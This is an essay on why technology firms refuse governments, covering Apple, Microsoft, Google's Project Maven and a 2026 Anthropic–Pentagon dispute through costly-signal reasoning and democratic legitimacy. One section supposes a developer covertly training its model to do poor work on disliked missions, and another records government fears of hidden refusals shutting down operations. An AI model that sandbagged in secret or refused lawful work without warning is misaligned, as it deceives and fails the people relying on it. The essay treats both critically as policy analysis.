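Ladar Levison closed his business, Lavabit, to keep the FBI from using its encryption keys. Reddit risked little when it objected to a few subpoenas, since the government would have had to persuade a judge to enforce them. Reddit may have cared about its users just as much, but Levison's refusal is better evidence of concern for users, because few owners who cared only about money would have closed their business.

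### When a refusal is evidence

A refusal is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a loyal firm is more likely to refuse than a self-interested one. If both kinds of firm would refuse, an outsider cannot tell from a refusal which kind of firm made it.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent belief that a firm is loyal, and thinks a loyal firm would refuse 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that refusing is good for business, so that a self-interested firm would refuse 60 percent of the time. Among 100 such firms, 24 of the 30 loyal ones refuse, and so do 42 of the 70 self-interested ones. After seeing a refusal, the observer should therefore believe the firm is loyal with probability

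0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36.

The refusal raises the probability that the firm is acting from loyalty from 30 percent to only about 36 percent. If refusing is so expensive that a self-interested firm would do it just 10 percent of the time, seven of the 70 self-interested firms refuse, and the probability rises to about 77 percent.

Five independent, profitable refusals would raise confidence that a firm is acting from loyalty to about 64 percent. Refusals that all serve the same marketing strategy are not independent, so they would raise it less.

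An expensive refusal is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals a motive because those without the motive would seldom accept the loss. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. In his main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers 2. Education does not change their productivity, but a given amount of it takes the more productive workers half as much effort and money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

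If the required education costs the less productive workers between 1 and 2, they will not get it, because the extra pay is only 1. It costs the more productive workers between 0.5 and 1, so they will get it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. With a lower requirement everyone would get the education, and with a higher one nobody would, so in both cases the employer would learn nothing.

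It is hard to judge a firm's loyalty from its response to a trivial or ruinous penalty, because a trivial one does not deter self-interested firms and a ruinous one deters even loyal firms. Yahoo gave in to a fine that doubled every week, but that is poor evidence that it did not care about its users.

Spence also subtracts a signal's other benefits from its cost. For a firm that refuses, these could include new customers, good publicity and easier recruitment. He includes psychological costs too, so if executives would be ashamed to comply, refusing may cost less than the firm's accounts suggest.

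His job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation, whereas Apple and Microsoft deal with the same customers for decades. A self-interested company might accept a loss this year so that people will trust it with their data for the next ten. A refusal therefore counts as a costly signal only if it looks expensive even after allowing for the long-term value of a good reputation.

### Apple and Microsoft

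In February 2016, prosecutors told the court that Apple's refusal appeared to rest on "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr 2019), a law professor's study of how American technology companies came to resist governments, quotes the filing. The accusation was plausible. Apple makes most of its money from devices and does not depend on using customers' data to target advertising, so it could promise privacy with less risk to its revenue than Facebook or Google could. Apple also told the public that customers expected it to do everything in its power to protect their information. If Apple believed this, it had a commercial reason to refuse, whether or not it was also acting out of loyalty.

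But Apple took a risk by fighting over a terrorist's phone. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock it and 38 percent said it should not. The *New York Times* also reported that Apple had asked the FBI to make its request under seal, which suggests that Apple wasn't seeking publicity. However, a sealed request would also have let Apple give in without its customers knowing. Apple's refusal is probably better evidence of loyalty than the 60 percent case in the example, but Apple still had a strong commercial motive.

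Microsoft's commercial motive is easier to see. In June 2013 newspapers, citing Edward Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA was collecting data directly from the servers of Microsoft and eight other companies. The companies denied giving it such access, but foreign customers had reason to worry. That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Microsoft received the warrant for the emails in Dublin that December.

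In the 2016 financial year Microsoft earned just over half its $85 billion in revenue outside the United States, according to figures that Eichensehr collects. The cost of one lawsuit was negligible by comparison, and foreign customers wanted to know whether an American warrant could reach data stored in Europe. A company that cared only about profit could easily have brought the same case.

Woods, in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns*, points out that many of the companies most resistant to surveillance had cooperated much more before Snowden's leaks in 2013. He concludes that they are opportunists who resist when the politics and the market favour it. The timing does not prove this, because executives and engineers also learned new facts that year. In October, for instance, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, which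 infuriated some of Google's engineers. The leaks gave companies both a commercial and a moral reason to change their behaviour, so the change alone cannot show which mattered more.

### Google

Google's managers wanted Project Maven and the larger contracts they hoped would follow, but they gave up the project because they needed the employees who objected. Eichensehr uses the episode to show that principle and profit can combine, because a company may act on its employees' values to retain its staff and do better in the long run as a result.

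The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether Google as a company was loyal to anyone. The resignations of about a dozen employees are better evidence of their own loyalties, although skilled engineers could easily find other work in 2018, so leaving was less of a sacrifice than it might have been.

Google's later behaviour provides evidence about its motives that is missing from most cases. By 2026 its employees had less bargaining power, and the company accepted classified military work under an all-lawful-uses clause. If Google had left Maven out of concern for the people under the drones, it would have had much the same reason to hesitate eight years later. The comparison is imperfect because Google had by then seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, and its executives said they had come to believe that democracies needed to lead in AI. But the simplest explanation for both decisions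 is that managers did what suited the company at the time.

### Anthropic

Anthropic refused the same contract term twice, with far more money at risk the second time. Through the winter, it mainly risked losing its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million. At the February meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth also threatened to cut it off from every other federal agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Amodei refused again two days later. The company later estimated that it could lose billions of dollars, so the second refusal is much stronger evidence than the first that it was not acting out of commercial interest.

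Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude briefly became the most downloaded app in the United States, and the company's revenue and valuation kept growing. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed briefs supporting it, which suggests that its standing had improved among potential recruits. It is hard to tell how many new employees or customers came because of the refusal.

These gains matter to motive only if Anthropic expected them when it refused. It could probably have foreseen some, since it had built its reputation on safety and giving in publicly would have angered many of its staff. Officials suspected a publicity campaign, and Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling".

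The private emails are some evidence against the claim that the company mainly wanted attention. Amodei was explaining his objections to the Pentagon in December, before newspapers covered the dispute, and his reasons were much the same as those he later gave in public. The company also spent weeks quietly exchanging contract drafts, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted attention.

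If a self-interested firm in Anthropic's position would have refused 30 percent of the time, belief in a non-commercial motive would rise from 30 to about 53 percent in the earlier example. Nobody can measure that refusal rate, but 10 percent seems too low for a company with so much of its reputation at stake, and 60 percent seems too high for one facing a government-wide ban. Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence of a non-commercial motive among the four companies, but it doesn't establish to whom or what Anthropic was being loyal.

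### If firms behave well, do their motives matter?

Protecting users can satisfy a company's values and also help sell its products. Eichensehr compares the companies' position to Swiss neutrality, which was always partly principled and partly strategic. An iPhone owner whose data stays private has little reason to care whether Apple acted from principle or for profit.

Profit may be a more dependable motive than principle. Principled executives retire, or lose their jobs as Pavel Durov did, while a company's need for foreign customers may last for decades. Outsiders can also strengthen a commercial motive without changing anyone's values. Civil liberties advocates and journalists criticised Amazon for being slower than its competitors to publish figures on government requests for data, and it issued its first report in June 2015.

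This is a good argument as long as the incentives stay the same. Eichensehr describes two ways they could change. After a terrorist attack, users might side with the government, and a company would gain little by resisting. Governments could also punish resistance more severely. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not produced messages that it said it did not store. They released him the next day, but a company might reasonably become less willing to resist if its employees risked more such arrests.

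Woods points out that Apple refused to help the FBI but decided a year later to build a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. Loyalty to customers does not explain the difference well, since Chinese customers needed protection from their government at least as much as Americans did. Apple's choices make more sense if it had far more to lose by defying China than by going to court in California. A loyal company might also have complied if it thought its Chinese users would be worse off without it. Apple argued this when it removed apps for evading censorship from its Chinese store. The argument may have been sincere, but complying also let Apple keep a very profitable market.

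A customer choosing a phone may need to know only the company's record. Motives matter when someone wants to predict what the company will do in a situation it has not faced, especially if resisting the government would hurt the company much more than before.

### Whom the refusals protected

| Refusal | Whom it could protect | Their connection to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone owners in every country | Customers |
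| Microsoft | People whose emails it stored abroad | Customers |
| Google | People in places that American drones were filming | Mostly strangers |
| Anthropic's limit on surveillance | Americans | Anyone the government might watch, customer or not |
| Anthropic's limit on weapons | Anyone an unreliable weapon might kill, including American troops | Mostly strangers |

Apple protected the widest group of customers, but that doesn't necessarily mean it cared equally about all of them. The same signing system protects iPhones everywhere, so Apple could hardly have defended it for Americans alone. Apple appealed to patriotism in its letter, citing "a love of our country" and the freedoms that the American government is supposed to protect.

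Microsoft's refusal defended Ireland's say over data stored under Irish law and the privacy of customers whose emails were held in Ireland. The case did nothing for equally innocent foreigners whose accounts were held in the United States.

Anthropic could choose more freely, because its limits were contract terms. It wrote the surveillance limit to cover only Americans and left the Pentagon free to analyse foreign intelligence. A practical argument for this is that defence and intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign threats, so a supplier that forbade it would have had almost nothing to sell them. Amodei was also concerned specifically that governments would turn AI on their own citizens. But the limit did not protect people abroad whom the Pentagon was watching, and American law gave them little protection.

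A company's loyalty to its customers covers people who use its product and may leave if it betrays them, but it need not extend to people on whom others use the product. The people in Maven's drone footage could not punish Google by closing an account. Google's employees argued against the project anyway, which makes their protest the clearest case in the four disputes of loyalty independent of commercial interest, although the Pentagon soon found other suppliers.

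Loyalty to fellow citizens can put a company in conflict with its government without extending to anyone abroad. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* observes that Hegseth and Amodei both appealed to American values and the American people. They were arguing about what loyalty to the United States required. Anthropic's surveillance limit fits half the definition of independent loyalty, because it would protect citizens if their own government acted against them.

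A company can also be loyal to a principle, such as never weakening its own encryption. It would then protect anyone the rule covered, whatever their nationality, but it might keep the rule even when breaking it would save lives. Loyalty to humanity would require the company to consider everyone its decision affected, including people harmed by the refusal itself. Robert Work raised the possibility of such harm when he argued that Maven's software might save soldiers and civilians from attack. None of the four refusals shows that a firm weighed everyone's interests. Anthropic came closest with its limit on autonomous weapons, though it said it might accept such weapons later.

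### Could technology firms be neutral?

Some companies have claimed a loyalty that extends beyond national borders. In February 2017, while Microsoft was still fighting the Irish case, its president, Brad Smith, called on the industry to become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland". He said companies should protect customers everywhere and should not help any government attack them.

Eichensehr divides this idea into two claims, that the companies are on a par with governments and that they are neutral between them. She thinks the first is partly true. Facebook had 2.13 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, and only about 11 percent of them lived in the United States or Canada. Such companies police crime on their services and send representatives to foreign capitals, and Denmark appointed an ambassador to deal with them. But they have no territory or armed forces, and they must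 obey the law wherever they do business.

She uses "neutrality" to mean giving no government special treatment, so a company would do for the United States only what it was willing to do for every other government. Apple came close to this position in court when it argued that foreign governments would soon demand any tool it built for the FBI.

She also predicts that the companies will resist when they have a plausible legal argument and can credibly claim to be defending users against a government. They will usually comply when they think users and the government are on the same side, as when a democracy enforces its own laws. This fits the Apple and Microsoft cases well, but it works less well in a dictatorship, where obeying local law may mean helping the government against users. She also accepts that the companies can misjudge what their users want.

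Woods rejects the comparison with states. Technology companies resist some governments, some of the time, and some companies sell the help that their competitors refuse. Cellebrite, for example, offers police a way into locked phones that Apple will not open. A company that successfully refuses is still subject to the state's power, since the FBI can try to persuade a judge or ask the legislature for a new law. Congress passed such a law, the CLOUD Act, in Microsoft's case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) gives an older example, in which Yahoo scoffed at a French court's 2000 order to block sales of Nazi memorabilia, then removed the items under threat of large fines.

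Governments have since become more assertive. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth describes how they use export controls on advanced chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms to gain control over AI. He attributes this to the power a few companies hold over the technology. If he is right, companies that look too much like rival states may give governments a stronger reason to control them.

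Even if companies achieved neutrality, it would not amount to loyalty to humanity, because a neutral party can treat an aggressor and its victim alike. Eichensehr recalls that Swiss banks continued business as usual with Germany during the Second World War, which helped the Nazi government obtain foreign currency for its war economy. An independent Swiss commission later found that neutrality had neither required nor prohibited Switzerland's gold purchases from Germany.

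Her explanation of why companies protect foreigners also depends on those foreigners being users. She notes that the US government claims it has no legal duty to spare people abroad from surveillance, and argues that technology companies could not make the same distinction between people at home and abroad without driving users away. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made a version of that distinction in their terms for the Pentagon, and Google reportedly has too. They may be able to do so because most of the foreigners an army watches with an AI model are not the developer's customers, or will never know which model the army used.

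Eichensehr anticipated that selling AI to armed forces might end the companies' attempt at neutrality. A neutral company would have to sell to every army or to none. Selling to every army would endanger security and human rights, and selling to none might be bad business. In October 2018 Smith said Microsoft would sell the Pentagon its most advanced technology. When asked whether it would also supply China's People's Liberation Army, he said this was "an issue we are going to have to work through".

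Anthropic did not try to be neutral. In his public refusal of February 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is accurate, this was also a costly signal, but of a commitment to keeping powerful AI from a rival of the United States. The company was willing to lose business both to help the United States against China and to limit what the US government could do to its own citizens.

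## Should a private firm be able to refuse an elected government?

Even a firm that refuses for unselfish reasons may have no right to make the final decision. Americans can vote a president out of office, and their representatives can question his officials and cut their budgets, but voters cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The officials who punished Anthropic, and the few outsiders who defended them in court, based much of their case on that difference.

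### Who answers for a war?

When Hegseth announced the penalties in February, he wrote that a company's terms of service would never outweigh the safety and readiness of American troops. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed for Anthropic, quotes Trump's complaint that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". In April, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon explained its position by pointing to a post in which Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of military operations belonged to the commander-in-chief and his department, not to a technology company.

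The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, developed this argument in the only outside brief supporting the government. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises its position that a company that sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may defend itself with the company's technology. O'Neill complained that Anthropic wanted to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it".

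Her colleague who filed the brief took a more careful position after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review. He also accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

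Armies have reason to worry about private firms refusing elected governments. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack Russian warships in Crimea with drone boats that relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink did not cover the area, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused an emergency request to extend coverage there. He later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but Ukrainians had elected their government, not him, to weigh it.

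Anthropic had much less control than Musk because it could not see or stop a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The company could enforce a contract term only after a breach, so "veto" describes that term poorly. The word fits better if Claude's training makes the model itself refuse a task, which is the risk the government's lawyers came to emphasise.

### Tools that soldiers can rely on

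At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of red lines inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", Bloomberg Government reports. Judge Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In his September opinion, he described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

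*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing before Lin, records a similar argument from another government lawyer, James Harlow. He said that the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot do this with a model, and that every update is another chance for someone to add a hidden restriction. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain a component that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models were far more opaque than hardware or even ordinary software.

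Harlow was right that Anthropic's models are opaque, but so are OpenAI's and Google's. The government needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular if it was going to exclude only that company. Harlow cited Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term and an executive's question about a military operation, which he took as a sign that a "corporate moral judgment" might end up in a later model.

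Claude's unpredictability is also an argument for one of Anthropic's limits. If a commander can't predict what Claude will do, it might fail to act when needed, as the judges feared, but it might also attack the wrong people, as Anthropic feared. Removing the company's restrictions helps only with the first risk.

### What the developer knows

Lin's March ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, describes the dispute as partly about expertise. Anthropic doubted Claude's readiness, but the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, had to decide what its AI tools could safely do.

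Anthropic trained Claude and could study its mistakes, while the Pentagon knew more about the enemy and about how many soldiers might die if it used something slower. Technical knowledge like Anthropic's is a better argument for a blunt warning than for a ban. An aircraft manufacturer publishes speed and load limits, and an air force may decide to exceed them in an emergency. By that standard, Anthropic should have disclosed what it knew, declined to certify uses it thought unsafe and left the final decision to the Pentagon.

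But a pilot who exceeds an aircraft's limits mostly endangers the crew, while a faulty autonomous weapon could kill civilians who never agreed to the risk. An engineer might reasonably refuse to supply such a weapon on moral grounds that depend on technical facts, even if the customer accepted all the blame.

Expertise supports the limit on surveillance even less. Reuters reports that Anthropic also opposed such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. That objection would still apply if Claude worked perfectly.

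### Conscience and the freedom not to sell

Other companies have refused to take part in lawful killing. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of several drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. Elected legislatures had kept the death penalty and the Supreme Court had upheld it. A year earlier Justice Samuel Alito had complained of a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty, in which opponents who could not persuade legislators or judges to ban it cut off the supply of drugs instead. States looked for other suppliers, passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret, and turned to other methods, such as nitrogen gas, which Alabama first used in 2024. Pfizer made executions harder to carry out, but the states still decided whether to have them.

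It is less obvious whose conscience a company follows. Unlike a conscript who refuses to fight, a chief executive speaks for shareholders and thousands of employees who may disagree. Catholic theologians told the D.C. Circuit in October that Anthropic's position conformed with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. That may persuade Catholics, but it would not entitle the company to impose its view on anyone else. However, Anthropic does not need that authority to turn down a contract, and it has to consider the consciences of the engineers who would do the work.

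Thayer accepts this freedom if the company declines the business altogether, but he objects to selling with reservations. Under that rule, a developer would have to supply everything or nothing, which could deprive the military of help that both sides wanted. It is also hard to argue that Anthropic dictated terms to elected officials when their own department had accepted those terms for about two years.

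TechNet and the other trade associations point out that the government has relied on commercial contracts for decades to get modern technology. If an agency can turn a disagreement over terms into a finding that a supplier threatens national security, they argue, companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. Thayer would answer that a restriction that seemed minor at signing may matter a great deal once officers have built their plans around the product. Long notice periods and help moving to another supplier would address much of that concern.

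Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth was using his authority for retribution and undermining the respect for law that had strengthened the military. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined other former security officials in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360 reports that they claimed Anthropic's position strengthened the government's global edge in AI. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges argued that courts should not simply defer whenever the executive invokes national security. Someone could accept all these arguments and still think Anthropic's two limits were mistaken, because the right to refuse without punishment includes the right to refuse for bad reasons.

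Civil-liberties groups with quite different politics united on free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The trade associations even called Claude an "expressive product" that the government was trying to make Anthropic alter. That claim could be too broad, because if every decision about a model's training is protected speech, Congress might also struggle to require safety restrictions that a developer did not want.

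### When the government decides what is lawful

The day before Hegseth's deadline, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. If he was right about the Pentagon's plans, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little at the time. They would also have added little protection if requiring lawful use already ruled out everything people feared.

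The government's lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. A provision of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly all Americans, because investigators might later need to search them. The public found out from Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it.

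For seven years, officials could say that the collection of phone records was lawful, and nobody outside government could dispute it except the phone companies that had received the orders. The surveillance court noted in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged one. The episode is a good reason not to rely on officials' assurances that a program is lawful, and almost as good a reason not to rely on companies to challenge it.

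A contract can avoid some of this trouble by naming the conduct it forbids, such as tracking Americans with purchased data, so that a new memo from a government lawyer does not change its meaning. Someone still has to interpret a broader phrase such as "mass surveillance", and if the company insists on doing so during an operation, Thayer's complaint becomes much stronger. A court could settle the dispute afterwards, provided the company learned of the use.

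In the Apple and Microsoft cases, investigators had persuaded a judge that they had grounds to search Farook's phone and the emails in Dublin. The Pentagon's dispute also differs from those cases because an agency generally does not need a warrant to buy Americans' location data and analyse it with AI, so a supplier's limit may be one of the few outside restraints on the agency.

Civil-liberties groups have asked Congress for years to close this gap. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Senate did not pass it. Privacy advocates think the law has fallen behind the technology. An opponent could reply that elected legislators considered the practice and left it legal, and that Anthropic was seeking by contract what its allies had failed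 to win in Congress. This objection has some force, but a contract binds only the customer who signs it and leaves Congress free to legislate either way.

### Rozenshtein's case for corporate resistance

Alan Rozenshtein worked on national security law at the Justice Department before he became a professor. His *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), prompted partly by Apple's fight with the FBI, argues that large technology companies have become an important check on the executive. The government now depends on these companies for surveillance because they carry and store most people's communications, and they have commercial and ideological reasons not to cooperate.

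He describes several ways they do so. Companies can stop helping voluntarily, insist that officials follow every legal procedure, and challenge doubtful demands in court. These steps slow surveillance and make each request more expensive. Companies can also redesign their products so that they no longer hold readable data, publicise what the government is doing, and lobby for new limits.

In Rozenshtein's account, much of the benefit of a firm's refusal comes from bringing other public institutions into the decision, which can help even if the firm is no wiser than the government. A judge who would otherwise hear only from prosecutors also hears from a well-funded opponent. Members of Congress learn about practices that the agencies would not have publicised. Within the executive, officials responsible for trade or diplomacy may object once a surveillance programme hurts American exports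 or angers an ally.

Microsoft's dispute over the Dublin emails followed this pattern closely. The company lost much of what it wanted, but elected legislators made the final decision. People who believe officials should answer to voters ought to welcome that kind of refusal.

Rozenshtein has doubts about companies redesigning their products to block searches. If Apple encrypts a phone so that the company itself cannot unlock it, investigators may get nothing from a search that a judge has approved. Apple has then made the tradeoff between public safety and privacy without a legislature weighing it. He therefore thinks companies strengthen self-government when they inform the public and bring disputes before courts and Congress, but weaken it when their technology blocks powers the law has granted. Their resistance can also leave the public worse off if it gives up a lot of safety for a little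 privacy. Companies also resist partly because it is profitable, which is a poor basis for a constitutional safeguard.

His argument applies only partly to AI developers. An email company receives demands about particular customers and can object to each one. Anthropic never saw what officers asked Claude to do, so its main chance to object came when it negotiated the contract, before there was any particular operation to challenge in court. It did, however, publicise the terms and force a debate about them.

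### Acting for people who never voted

A company's promise to serve humanity does not give it a mandate from humanity. Good intentions do not make up for the lack of a mandate. Neither does being right about what people need, just as a stranger's skill as an investor does not entitle him to manage your savings. The company might be wrong next time, and people would have no way to remove it.

A company needs a democratic mandate only to the extent that it governs other people. When Google left Project Maven, it decided what its own engineers would do, and the Pentagon went on building the system with other companies. If Google had been the only possible supplier, its departure would have temporarily set American defence policy, and the people living under that policy could fairly have asked who gave Google the right to set it. A refusal therefore becomes both more effective and harder to justify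 as the firm becomes harder to replace.

The government's mandate has limits too. American voters elected Trump, but the lives of Iranians and Venezuelans, who had no vote, may depend on how his forces use AI. Some philosophers hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle implies nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything, which no state comes close to allowing.

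When an American company and the American government disagree about harm to foreigners, neither can claim those foreigners' consent. The government can argue that it at least answers to voters, while the company can argue that refusing to help with harm ordinarily needs less justification than causing it. The company's argument does not make it the foreigners' representative, and it would be weak if refusing left them worse off, for example because the military used a less accurate weapon instead.

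### Refusing openly

A company that refuses openly takes relatively little power away from elected officials, because they know what the company will not provide and can look for it elsewhere, argue with the company in public or ask Congress for a law. A company that goes to court gives up more control, because it accepts that a judge may order it to comply.

Covertly degrading a product is much harder to defend. Suppose a developer signed an all-lawful-uses clause, then trained its model to do poor work on missions the developer disliked. Soldiers would rely on a tool that could fail without warning, and voters would never learn of the disagreement. The developer would be deciding military policy while denying it. Even with a good motive, this would not be conscientious objection, because the developer would be deceiving the people who depended on it instead of declining to help them.

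Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, used this difference in its defence. He told Lin that a real saboteur would not take a principled public stand about usage limits but would, according to Parloff's account, "promise anything" and then carry out the sabotage. His argument is persuasive about what Anthropic had done but less reassuring about the future, since a company that loses an open argument is more tempted to try a hidden method. However, the government produced no evidence that Anthropic intended to do so.

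Trained refusals can surprise a customer even when the developer hides nothing, because a developer cannot list in advance every request its model will decline. A developer that wants to refuse honestly should therefore tell the customer what it has trained the model to decline and let the customer test the model. It should also make refusals easy to recognise, because an officer who sees a clear refusal can switch to another tool, but one who receives bad work that looks finished may act on it. These steps would address much of the worry about unreliable tools, though they would not satisfy someone who thinks the military should get whatever the law allows.

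### Leaving it to Congress

A statute would avoid several of these problems. It would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and the legislators who passed it would have to face voters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) already relies on rules set by Congress on the narrower question of penalties. It says the Pentagon's power over supply-chain risks "deserves serious respect", but adds that Congress also set rules for how the Pentagon must use it.

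The drawback of leaving such decisions to government is the wait. Anthropic decided to limit access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) calls the project a cartel and warns that large companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller ones, but says that waiting for Congress and various regulators would be far worse.

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon for information about autonomous weapons. Recent defence acts require the Pentagon to tell legislators when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Senator Warren pointed out that using such weapons in war is still legal under these requirements.

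In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The first two bans closely match Anthropic's limits. If Congress passed them, the argument about a private company overruling elected officials would largely no longer apply to those uses.

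Slotkin sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so members often attach proposals to it that would struggle to pass alone. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon before the current bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June after politically charged debates, including one about the war with Iran (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). So eight months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the bill had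 not yet put any new limit on military AI into law.

Katsas expected AI to change completely in three months, and an annual bill cannot keep up. Congress could still regulate how the military uses AI, because a rule that a person must authorise each killing does not depend on which model the Pentagon has bought. Technical standards for particular systems would go out of date much faster, so Congress would probably have to leave those to an agency.

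Congress might also side with Hegseth and require every military AI supplier to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic would then be opposing a law that Congress had debated and passed, instead of a cabinet secretary's memo. The democratic case against its limits would be much stronger, but the company could still decline the business unless the law also compelled it to sell.

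## What do these cases predict for a steward of advanced AI?

No court has decided whether the president can order an AI developer to supply the armed forces. Forecasts about a steward must therefore start from what happened when firms refused to provide less important things.

| Case | What the government wanted | Whether and how it got it | Delay | Cost to the firm | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
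| Apple, 2016 | Software to help the FBI guess one phone's passcode | It never got the software, but bought another way into the phone | About six weeks | Legal costs and official criticism | Apple's control over what it signs; no precedent for either side |
| Microsoft, 2013–18 | One customer's emails from Dublin | Yes, after Congress changed the law | More than four years | Legal costs and a formal contempt finding | The CLOUD Act, with a narrow right to object |
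| Google, 2018 | Continued work on Project Maven | Yes, from Palantir and others | Little or none | A contract worth $9–15 million and a chance at larger ones | A ban on weapons work, until Google dropped it in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude for all lawful uses | Not from Anthropic, but other suppliers accepted such terms | Hours to sign a replacement, months to remove Claude | Its Pentagon business and some other customers | Its two limits, and two rulings that higher courts may change |

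Microsoft held out longest of the four firms, and only it had something the government could not get from another company. That makes its position the closest to a steward's. Prosecutors could have asked Ireland for the emails under a treaty but chose not to, and the case ended with a law that compelled Microsoft to hand over the data.

### What helped the firms refuse

Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic all benefited from unsettled law. Judges disagreed about whether a 1789 statute covered writing software, and Congress had not considered emails stored abroad when it wrote the 1986 Act. Unsettled law gives a firm time and makes the government wary of losing. But a dispute can lead Congress or the courts to settle the question. After the CLOUD Act, no American email company could repeat Microsoft's argument, so a steward that refuses years from now may find fewer legal questions open.

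Courts helped because they were independent and mostly sat in public, though Yahoo had to argue its case in secret. Publicity brought the other firms allies, from Ireland's government to the employees of Anthropic's competitors. It also carried a risk, since Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the penalties. But if Anthropic had not spoken publicly, it could not have won its free-speech claim and would have had to rely on its other arguments.

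All four firms earned most of their money from customers other than their own governments. A steward might too, although a government could quickly shrink that income by banning the steward's exports or its dealings with contractors.

Finally, the government usually had another way to get what it wanted. The four cases share most of these conditions, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. The firms that gave way or lost control in other disputes lacked at least one, such as money for lawyers or an independent court, which suggests that the conditions helped.

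### Why having no rivals may hurt a steward

A government that can get a similar product elsewhere has little reason to force an unwilling firm. Suppose the refused system is worth V to the government, its best substitute is worth S, and forcing the firm would do the government C worth of harm through lawsuits, political trouble and lost cooperation. The government gains from force only if V − S is greater than C.

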